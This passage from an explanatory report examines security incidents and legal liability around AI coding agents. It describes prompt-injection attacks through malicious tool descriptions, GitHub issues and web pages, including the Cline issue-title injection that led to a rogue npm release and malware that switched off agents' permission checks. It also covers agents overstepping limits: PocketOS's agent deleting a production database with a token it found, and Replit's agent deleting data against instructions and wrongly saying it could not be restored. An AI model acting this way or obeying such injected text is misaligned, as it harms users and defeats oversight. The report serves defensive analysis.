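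| The earlier conversation | 89% | 67% |
| The list of installed tools | 86% | 85% |

Once an agent had chosen the tool, it usually handed over nearly everything. Qwen3-8B's copies of requests had an average similarity of 0.99 to the originals, and its copies of conversations averaged 0.85.

The attack succeeded less often against a real product. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 attempts, though what it then passed on was still close to the original. It had 20 tools to choose from, far more than the simulated users had, and the researchers had found that the attack works less well when there are more legitimate tools. The lower rate may be due as much to the number of tools as to the model. Even so, about one in five is a high rate for a tool that someone might leave installed for months.

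Four detectors, including one made for MCP tools, missed between 97 and 100 percent of the malicious descriptions, presumably because there was no suspicious command to find. Two methods of training a model to resist injections did better, reducing the rate at which Llama-3-8B chose the malicious tool, when the target was the user's request, from 43 percent to 8 and 10 percent. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the training having made the model worse at using tools in general, but their figures support that only in part. The trained models did fill in tools' inputs less well, but the rate at which they chose the correct honest tool fell only from 18 percent to 15 and 17 percent. Little can be learned from the test about useful agents, because even the original 18 percent success rate was so poor.

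The researchers assumed that the user had already installed the malicious tool, and they did not test sending data. In most of the successful attacks, that tool was the first and only one the agent called, so an attacker would get whatever the programmer had typed or pasted, but not the files the agent would have opened later. Jia and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### Recent attacks on coding assistants

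In July 2026 the security company Noma Labs described an attack that leaked private data much as Invariant Labs' had, but without a user prompting the agent. GitHub had launched Agentic Workflows that year, in which an agent responds automatically to events in a repository. In Noma's test, the agent ran when someone assigned an issue, and it could read all of an organisation's repositories. The researchers wrote an issue that posed as a request from a sales executive, and the agent responded by posting the README of a private repository as a public comment. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them after trying several wordings.

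Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the configuration. That seems fair, since an agent that answers the public rarely needs private files. But customers need to know about the danger before they can configure their agents safely. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation, but GitHub had not added one.

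In October, Adversa AI used a web page to attack GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that programmers run from the command line. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that the page contained scrambled instructions, which safety filters could not read, and the means to unscramble them. The agent decoded and followed the instructions, and 28 seconds later the attacker's server received a file of the kind that holds a project's passwords. One model did this in half of the attempts and two others refused, but users who leave model selection on automatic do not know which model they are using. GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability.

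Researchers have since found related flaws in the web browsers built into coding tools. Smith (2026) reported on 2 November, in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, that the flaws affect Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. A hostile page could steal credentials, reach files on the programmer's computer and get an agent to switch off its own safeguards.

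Coding agents also have ordinary programming errors, which attackers can combine with injections. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to trigger 44 vulnerabilities in five popular open-source agents. Twelve of these vulnerabilities now have entries in the public catalogue.

These examples are all demonstrations by researchers, but the largest documented leak of real company material involved no attacker. In September 2026 Glow Labs announced that it had found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. Programmers had asked agents to prove that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepted images for pull requests only through a browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some posted screenshots to public repositories instead. In 93 percent of cases the repository was under an employee's own username,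 outside the company's GitHub organisation, so the company's security staff would not normally check it. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that at one software vendor more than a dozen agents saved the method for reuse and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week. Some showed features weeks or months from release.

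### Whether the owner took reasonable measures

A trade secret is protected without registration, but only while the information meets a legal definition, and a leak through an agent may put that in doubt. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has a very similar definition and requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". Private source code and plans for an unreleased product can qualify under both.

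Reasonable measures need not be perfect. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers had flown over a half-built chemical plant to photograph a secret process. A US appeals court held that du Pont did not have to build a roof over the site to keep its secret. In *Rockwell v. DEV Industries* (1991), another appeals court judged what was reasonable by weighing the cost of a precaution against its benefit, and treated this as usually a question for a jury.

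Courts consider who inside a company can access its secrets. In *Abrasic 90 v. Weldcote Metals* (2019), a federal court in Illinois refused an injunction to a company that had no confidentiality agreements and had done little to limit which employees could open its files. Germany's Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart went further in 2020, requiring at a minimum that a company give secrets only to people who may need them for their work and who have a duty of confidentiality.

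No court appears to have decided whether giving an agent broad access counts against the owner of a trade secret. Suppose a delivery-software company keeps its routing algorithm in a private repository, and an agent with a token for every repository publishes it after following instructions in a stranger's GitHub issue. A rival that copied the algorithm would argue that the company broke the need-to-know rule by giving the agent that token, that a narrower token would have cost nothing, and that researchers had been publishing warnings since May 2025. The company would reply that the repository was private, that its staff had signed confidentiality agreements, and that it had no more duty to foresee the attack than du Pont had to put a roof over its unfinished plant to block aerial photography.

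The company probably has the better case if the token was its only lapse, because courts consider a company's precautions as a whole. Its case weakens each year as such attacks become better known. The software vendor whose agents routinely posted screenshots in public would have a much weaker case, at least if its managers knew about the posts.

Using an outside AI model doesn't normally end secrecy, as long as the supplier has agreed to keep the customer's material confidential. The risk is greater when an employee pastes code into a personal account whose terms let the supplier train on that code.

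### What publication does to a secret

The US Supreme Court stated the basic rule in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984): an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. The rule makes no exception for accidental disclosure. But a California appeals court said in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004) that posting a secret online does not necessarily destroy it if the posting is so obscure or brief that competitors don't learn of it. Under the European definition, secrecy similarly depends on whether people in the relevant field generally know the information or can readily get it.

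The maker of the delivery software therefore has a strong reason to find the pull request quickly. If it removes the text within an hour and the records show no visitors, it can argue that the algorithm is still secret. If the text stays on a popular project for three months, that argument would be very unlikely to succeed.

The company could sue the stranger who posted the issue, if it can find him. US law forbids acquiring a trade secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation and electronic espionage, and a disguised instruction to an agent looks like misrepresentation. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence made a similar claim against a rival, which it accused of using prompt injection to extract its model's standing instructions. Whether prompt injection counts as improper means remains unsettled. A competitor that merely came across the company's algorithm in public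 is harder to sue, because the company would have to show that the competitor knew, or had reason to know, that the algorithm was a secret released by theft or by mistake.

If the algorithm belonged to a client, the client could sue the company that deployed the agent, most likely for breach of their confidentiality agreement, since a contract claim usually does not depend on what anyone knew or intended. The deployer might then try to recover its losses from the supplier of the model or the connector, but the supplier's standard terms usually limit its liability.

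### When the agent copies someone else's code

Leaked code remains under copyright, so a rival may learn the method from it but may not copy the text. An agent's owner can also infringe copyright if the agent puts other people's code into the owner's product. A model can reproduce passages it memorised in training, and an agent can copy a file it found on the web.

Copyright protects the way a programmer wrote the code but doesn't stop others from imitating its function. In the United States, a company can infringe copyright without knowing it. If the copyright owner registered the work in time, a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know. Open-source licences let anyone copy code on certain conditions, such as crediting the author or releasing any derived program under the same licence. A US appeals court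 held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that breaking such conditions can be copyright infringement. If an agent copies open-source code and drops the licence notice, the agent's owner could be liable for infringement.

Most of the lawsuits so far concern how developers trained their models. In June 2025, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after the ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of market harm. That February, a court in Delaware had rejected fair use in a case about a legal search tool built from a competitor's material. None of these decisions determines whether a passage a model produces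 infringes copyright.

The best-known case about code, *Doe v. GitHub*, began in 2022, when programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot's reuse of open-source code. They claimed that it breached the code's licences and a US law against removing copyright notices. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim about notices because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. He let the claim about licences continue, and the programmers appealed the question of identical copies to the Ninth Circuit. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple requests. The decision was open to appeal.

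These defendants all supplied models or AI tools. No court appears to have ruled on a company that sold a product containing code its agent had copied. Such a company would have trouble avoiding liability as OpenAI's users did, because it chose to publish and sell the result.

### What suppliers promise to pay

Suppliers have tried to reassure customers with indemnities, promises to defend a customer against certain claims and pay the resulting judgment or settlement. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered business customers some protection against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. Consumers generally get less protection or none.

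The conditions on suppliers' indemnities matter a good deal for agents. GitHub's terms have required Copilot customers to turn on a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. Suppliers commonly exclude cases where the customer should have known of the infringement, and output that the customer has modified or combined with other technology, which programmers do all the time. Many terms also exclude claims that arise from material the customer provided.

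If the delivery company's agent searches the web for a faster sorting routine, finds one under a restrictive licence and pastes it into the product, the supplier could argue that its indemnity covers only what the model generated, not code that the customer's agent fetched from a web page. The customer could reply that the model wrote every line that went into the product. The answer would depend on the contract's wording, much of which dates from when these tools mainly suggested the next few lines of code. Even an indemnity that applies would not normally pay for withdrawing the product and rewriting it.

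## Cline: a bug report that led to a malicious software release

The researchers who attacked Copilot and the GitHub connector got agents to reveal private information. An agent that runs commands where a company builds its software can do wider harm, because an attacker who controls it may be able to change what the company's customers install. This probably happened in early 2026 to Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name with about five million installs. On 17 February someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent that users had not asked for.

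### An assistant that took instructions from anyone

Cline's code is open source, and strangers report bugs by posting issues on its GitHub page. On 21 December 2025, the company set up an assistant, running Claude Opus 4.5, to sort and answer them. The assistant ran on GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary computers. Each new issue started the assistant's workflow, which copied the issue's title into the model's prompt. The assistant could run any command on the temporary computer, and Cline had set it to respond to anyone with a GitHub account.

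The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. In *Clinejection* (2026) he describes an issue title that looked like an error message and contained an instruction for the agent to install a helper program before continuing. Installing the program ran the attacker's code before the model could inspect it. Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude followed the instruction every time, though he doesn't say how many tests he ran.

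The assistant's formal permissions were limited. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), it could read the project's code and write to issues, but could not change the code. The only secret it could reach directly was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. But its workflow shared storage with another workflow that had much broader permissions.

### Why attackers want to run code in a build system

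A build system is the set of computers and scripts that turns source code into finished releases. To save time, GitHub Actions keeps a cache of components that workflows have already downloaded. Any workflow on a repository's main branch can read from this cache and add to it, even if nobody intended it to. Another Cline workflow, which published a test version every night, loaded components from the same cache.

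GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite a file in the cache. But since November 2025 it had been deleting old files as soon as a repository's cache grew past 10 gigabytes. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine components, then store altered ones under the same names. That night, the publishing workflow would load the altered components and run the attacker's code.

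The publishing workflow held the tokens that Cline used to release software on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and on two marketplaces for code-editor extensions. Cline used these tokens for test versions, but they also worked for production releases, because a marketplace token covers all of a publisher's extensions and an npm token covers every version of a package. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each production release, but someone who stole the tokens could upload a version without going through Cline's release process.

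A stolen publishing token is more useful to a thief than the contents of a leaked document, because it lets the thief run code on the computers of people who trust the publisher, many of whom install updates automatically. Programmers are especially useful targets because their computers often hold source code, passwords and their own publishing tokens, which the thief can use to attack the next set of users.

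### Seven weeks of warnings

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, sent a message to Cline's chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. The only reply was a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

By then, someone else had found the flaw. For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used a Claude-based investigation tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity. He found that on 28 January an account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i", had posted an issue on Cline's real repository. Its title closely resembled Khan's test. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Khan had run his tests in a public repository,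 where they had been visible since 2 January, and Bargury thinks the attacker copied them from there.

After publication, Cline began replacing its tokens. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that he still had working Cline tokens for npm and one of the marketplaces. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token and found no unauthorised releases. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one.

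Someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. Earlier versions had come from GitHub's automated system with a signed record of their origin, but this one came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. npm accepted it anyway because the old token was still valid. The malicious version remained the current one for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. Cline marked the malicious version as deprecated at 11:30.

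Version 2.3.0 had about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected computers is unknown, because automated systems also download packages and one user may download the same version several times.

The only substantive change in the release was an added command to install OpenClaw. Cline calls this harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith considers it dangerous because OpenClaw can run commands, read the whole disk and keep working in the background. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. That answers most of Likhith's concern about this release, but the thief could have published something much worse.

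### Which links are proved

Nobody has publicly shown every step from the bug report to the release.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue could make the assistant run code | Khan's tests on a copy, and Cline's agreement | Proved |
| Someone tried this on Cline's real repository | GitHub activity archive | Proved |
| The assistant obeyed | No public log | Inferred |
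| Altered components reached the publishing workflow | Unusual failures from 31 January to 3 February, typical of a tool Khan had written for such attacks | Likely |
| The thief got the npm token this way | Timing, and a workable route | Inferred |
| Someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's investigation | Proved |

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief took the token, and Khan calls the bug-report route only "the most obvious path". Cline's account describes what an attacker could have done but gives no evidence from its logs that one did it. It is still a strong inference that the thief used this route, because the attempt, the failures and the anonymous email came in the right order within two weeks, and no one has suggested another route.

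The attacker's identity and motive are less certain. Bargury suspects a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw, partly because the same account had just tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The release also installed a legitimate program, which fits that theory. But most bug hunters would not publish an unauthorised release to thousands of strangers, and no one has shown that the person who posted the issue also published the release.

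### Attacks that used the victim's own agent

At Cline, the attacker probably got in through the agent. In two attacks the previous summer, the attackers got in by other means and then tried to use coding agents already on their victims' computers.

Amazon Q is the coding assistant of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In July 2025 an attacker obtained a GitHub token from its build system. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) acknowledges that the token gave more access than the system needed. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS shipped that code to users in version 1.84.0. According to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the code would have called the user's own Q agent. The attacker's instructions were to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a syntax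 error kept them from reaching the agent.

The attack on Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, succeeded. In late August 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw that made one of Nx's GitHub workflows run part of a pull request's title as a command. No language model was involved at this stage. According to Nx, the attacker then made its publishing workflow run a malicious script, which stole the npm token. An advisory on the website of CIRCL, a Luxembourg security centre, says the attacker began publishing infected versions at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on 26 August, and npm had removed most of them by 10:44 p.m.

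About four hours was enough time for the malware to do serious damage. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that it published the secrets of more than 1,700 users in public GitHub repositories. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, more than 700 of them from one organisation. Like Cline, many victims were slow to revoke their tokens. Almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the repositories that exposed them.

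The malware also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on each computer, switched off their permission checks and prompted them to list files that might hold secrets. This worked in under a quarter of cases. About half of the victims had no such agent, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and many searches covered only Nx's own folder. Refusals became more common when the attacker rewrote the prompt to describe the agent as an authorised security tester. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files that leaked this way. Ordinary code therefore did most of the damage, but today's agents are more capable than those of 2025 and might search more effectively.

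Users could have avoided both the Cline and the Nx releases by waiting a day or two before installing new versions. StepSecurity sells a tool that enforces such a delay, with a default of two days. But the delay also postpones urgent security fixes, unless users make exceptions for them.

### How common the weakness is

Other projects have made Cline's mistake. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 13,392 GitHub workflows that use AI. Their program checks whether a stranger's text can reach a model's prompt, and whether the model or a later script can then act on it. It flagged 519 workflows. After reading the code, the researchers judged 496 of them exploitable, or 3.7 percent of all the workflows they examined.

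In 103 of the 496 workflows, as at Cline, a stranger's text reached an agent that could use tools. In 419, a script acted on the model's answer. Both counts include the 26 workflows that had both problems. The consequences ranged from mislabeling an issue to running commands. Wang and colleagues did not attack the live projects, so some of these flaws may be harder to exploit than they look.

Wang and colleagues also studied 1,033 ready-made components that developers can use to add AI to a workflow. Only 21 had a setting for who may trigger them. Anthropic's component, which Cline used, is one of the 21, but Cline had set it to let anyone trigger it. Cline had not replied to Khan, and other maintainers were often unresponsive too. Of the 496 flaws, other people had already reported 153, which remained unfixed. The researchers chose 187 of the rest to report first, but 102 of the affected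 repositories had no private way to receive a report. When they wrote the paper, they had heard back about only 26 flaws, 24 of which maintainers had accepted or fixed.

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, ran attacks on real GitHub workflows in their own temporary repositories. They tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and at least one serious attack succeeded against each. The most dangerous attacks used the file that holds a project's standing instructions for its coding agent. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request, and the agent that reviews the request may load the file as if the project's owner had written it. This avoids much of the resistance that newer models have to commands in an ordinary message.

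The researchers favoured the attacker by changing the trigger of Google's workflow so that requests from outsiders could reach its secrets. They also tested only workflows that start without human approval. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run would block these attacks whenever the maintainer refused, but it would defeat much of the purpose of automating the review.

The live tests also showed that simulations can miss attacks that work in practice. Isbarov and colleagues compared the results of 69 possible attacks on GitHub with those from three well-known test suites that use simulated tools. Fourteen of the attacks worked on GitHub. One suite missed ten of these and the other two missed all fourteen, mainly because the simulated computers did not contain the credentials that GitHub leaves on real ones.

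Agents can have flaws that do not depend on how a project deploys them. Lv and colleagues triggered 44 vulnerabilities in coding agents, including eight in Cline, although none of those eight is in the public catalogue yet. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent on average, so makers could easily run one before each major release. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* lists another flaw, in a component that Cline's command-line program uses. It let any website a programmer visited send instructions to the agents running on the programmer's computer.

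A good benchmark score does not guarantee that an auditing tool will work on real software. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, present a scanner that found 40 of 42 known flaws in samples they had assembled, with six false alarms. When Lv and colleagues ran the same scanner on Langflow, a popular program for building agents, it found nothing that they could confirm, while their own tool found 11 vulnerabilities. They were testing a rival's tool, but the difference is plausible because their tool runs the agent to check each suspected flaw, whereas the scanner only reads the code.

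### What a software maker must report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, wherever they are based. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 makers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the products' security. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

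| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The maker sends these reports through a single online platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. Unlike the GDPR's rules on breaches, these duties apply even if no personal data leaks.

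If the Cline release happened today, the company would almost certainly have to report it as a severe incident. The Act's preamble gives the example of an attacker who introduces malicious code into the channel a maker uses to release security updates. Even if OpenClaw is not malicious, the definition also covers incidents capable of leading to malicious code in a product or on a user's system, and someone with Cline's publishing token could have released anything.

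The 24 hours would start on 17 February at the latest, when Cline learned of the release. But a regulator could argue for 9 February, when Khan published signs that someone had tampered with the nightly workflow, or for 10 February, when Cline received the warning about working tokens. Cline could answer that it had only an anonymous claim and had found no bad releases. That answer would be weaker if the company had not checked the tokens properly.

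Khan's first report would not have started the reporting deadline, so the rules would not have made Cline answer him. On 1 January there was no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaw, and the flaw was in Cline's build system, not in the product its users ran. From December 2027 makers must also have a policy for handling reports from researchers, provide a contact address and fix vulnerabilities in their products without delay. Cline has said it is setting up a formal process with deadlines for its replies.

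The Act exempts open-source software that its makers do not supply commercially. Cline probably could not use this exemption because it sells services to businesses alongside its free software. Many of the volunteer projects in Wang and colleagues' sample could use it. Companies that break the reporting rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies cannot be fined solely for missing the 24-hour deadline.

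### What users can claim

The United States has no general law requiring software makers to report such incidents, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about their security. Users who suffer a loss can sue for negligence, and the warnings Cline left unanswered would be strong evidence against it. But many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and software licences, including most open-source ones, usually disclaim liability. Even so, in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta Air Lines proceed with a claim of gross negligence against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had disrupted Delta's flights the previous summer.

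The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers destroyed or corrupted data, and a maker cannot exclude this liability by contract. But only individuals can claim, and not for data they use for professional purposes. A student who lost her photographs to a malicious update might recover the cost of restoring them, while a software company that lost its code would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law.

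## PocketOS: a production database deleted with no attacker involved

An agent can do as much damage by mistake as a thief can with a stolen token. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent working for the company took about nine seconds to delete the database that held those firms' live records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

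The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud host. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether he would get the data back. Mahmoud Abdelwahab published Railway's account after the company had recovered the data. Each man had a reason to stress the other side's mistakes, and neither account includes the full log of the agent's session.

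### Nine seconds

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. It needed a Railway token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.

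The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the volume's ID and a delete command. The volume held the live production database. Railway's server accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, along with the backups that PocketOS could see.

On Railway's website, Crane would have had 48 hours to undo the same deletion. But the agent used the API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, and the API had no such delay. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers' automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out any valid command immediately.

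Crane then asked the agent for an explanation. It listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, although Crane and many headline writers called it a confession. A model asked such a question produces a plausible answer from the text in its context, which by then included the rules and the result. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advised readers to be sceptical of details from the chatbot. The main facts don't depend on those details, since Crane published the command and Railway agrees about what the command did.

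Coding agents quite often try to access stored credentials. The security company Sophos looked at a week of alerts from its customers' Windows computers in June 2026. According to The Hacker News, credential access made up 56.2 percent of the coding-agent activity that Sophos blocked, and the most common trigger was a program decrypting the passwords saved in a browser. The agents were mostly doing ordinary work for programmers. The figure covers only blocked activity on computers belonging to one company's customers, so it doesn't show how often agents do this overall.

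### What the rules covered and what the token allowed

Both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written rules. One was never to guess. Another, as the agent quoted it, prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule, taken literally, did not cover deleting a cloud volume. Any experienced programmer would have seen that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to a database. Neither rule mentioned tokens found in other files.

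Better rules might have helped, but they would still have been text in the agent's context, which the model usually follows but not always. Crane makes this point too, and argues that the services an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

Railway enforced the limits on the token, but they were far too wide. Crane writes that every Railway token gives complete control and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, or to one project and one environment within it. Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Other customers seem to have missed it too. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, on Railway's forum, sungkhum asked what the company would change, and someone replied that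 scoped keys would be nice to have.

The narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes them as limiting where a token works, but not which commands it allows. Crane needed a token for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the live system, a token restricted to that system would presumably still have let the agent delete its volume. Only a token restricted to domain commands would have followed the principle of least privilege. Railway offers such permissions to outside apps that act for a user, through a separate login system.

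Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. This is probably the most useful change, because it works whatever the reason for the deletion and requires no setup by the customer. It does not protect against an agent that has the database password and deletes the records inside the volume. To recover those records, a company needs backups that the agent cannot reach.

Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. Asking for the volume's name would not be enough, since an agent can type it. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool, and an agent that finds an old token on the disk can bypass the server, just as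 the agent in this incident bypassed the website.

### What PocketOS recovered

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined in those three months were still paying for PocketOS but no longer had accounts in it.

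Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, as Crane announced in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduces. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all of it back. The harm was therefore limited to a chaotic weekend, a lot of manual work and some damage to PocketOS's reputation with its customers.

The two sides also disagree about the backups. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane concluded that his were gone. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups of every customer's data at another site. The recovery suggests he is right that the data survived. But he doesn't explain why, for more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

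If the rental firms had been in the European Union, they might also have had to notify regulators, because the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss.

### Replit and the missing configuration file

A similar accident had happened nine months earlier. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and hosts applications. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

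Lemkin's instruction was much clearer than the rules at PocketOS, but it failed too. The main difference is that Replit supplied the agent, the database and the hosting, so Lemkin could complain to one company that was able to fix the whole problem, while Crane had to deal with several. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, now lists the Replit case among failures with no adversary.

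*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. Environment variables are settings that programs share, often including passwords and keys. As at PocketOS, a small obstacle led the agent to use whatever it could access, and some of what is known comes from the agent's own admission. A host can restore a deleted volume, but the owner of an exposed password has to replace it and hope that nobody has used it.

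Researchers have paid less attention to leaks of this kind than to attacks. The Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes therefore jointly tested whether agents expose sensitive data when users make harmless requests (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

### Cyera's count of 188 cases

The most widely quoted figure for accidents like these comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses, and in 188 of these an AI system had damaged a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

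Cyera's figures don't show that 55 percent of agent incidents have no attacker, because the other 156 cases may have involved an attacker or may just not have affected live systems. Elsewhere, Cyera describes the 188 only as the cases that "hit production".

The study's numbers are also inconsistent. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so. The text gives 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, while the chart beside it shows 69 and 10.

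Some of Cyera's examples are doubtful cases of damage by an agent. They include robotaxis that stopped in traffic, and a Sears chatbot whose customer records were in a publicly accessible database, which sounds like an ordinary mistake by whoever set it up. Another is a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, which Amazon blamed on badly configured access controls, not AI. Several others are complaints users posted on GitHub, and it isn't clear what Cyera did to verify them.

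Public records can also be wrong. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from one of the trackers Cyera used, reports significant data loss at PocketOS in a summary labelled as AI-generated. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours seems to be the time between the deletion and Crane's post, and Crane had restored the old backup by then.

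Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to the arrival of autonomous coding tools in companies. The rise is probably real, but Claude Code and Devin, two of the tools they name, were on sale well before then. More people using agents, and more people reporting accidents after the publicity about Replit, would produce the same increase. We can't calculate an accident rate from the count without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

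The best-supported finding is that in nearly all the deletions, a coding agent could run commands or change a code repository, and nobody had to confirm destructive commands. In one case, an agent deleted much of a Windows drive, including user profiles and project files, after its user left it unattended for about 40 minutes. A separate research project, YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files and classed 158 as confirmed incidents and 49 as demonstrated exploits. The two collections probably overlap, but together they leave little doubt that such accidents are common enough to plan for.

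### Who pays under the contracts

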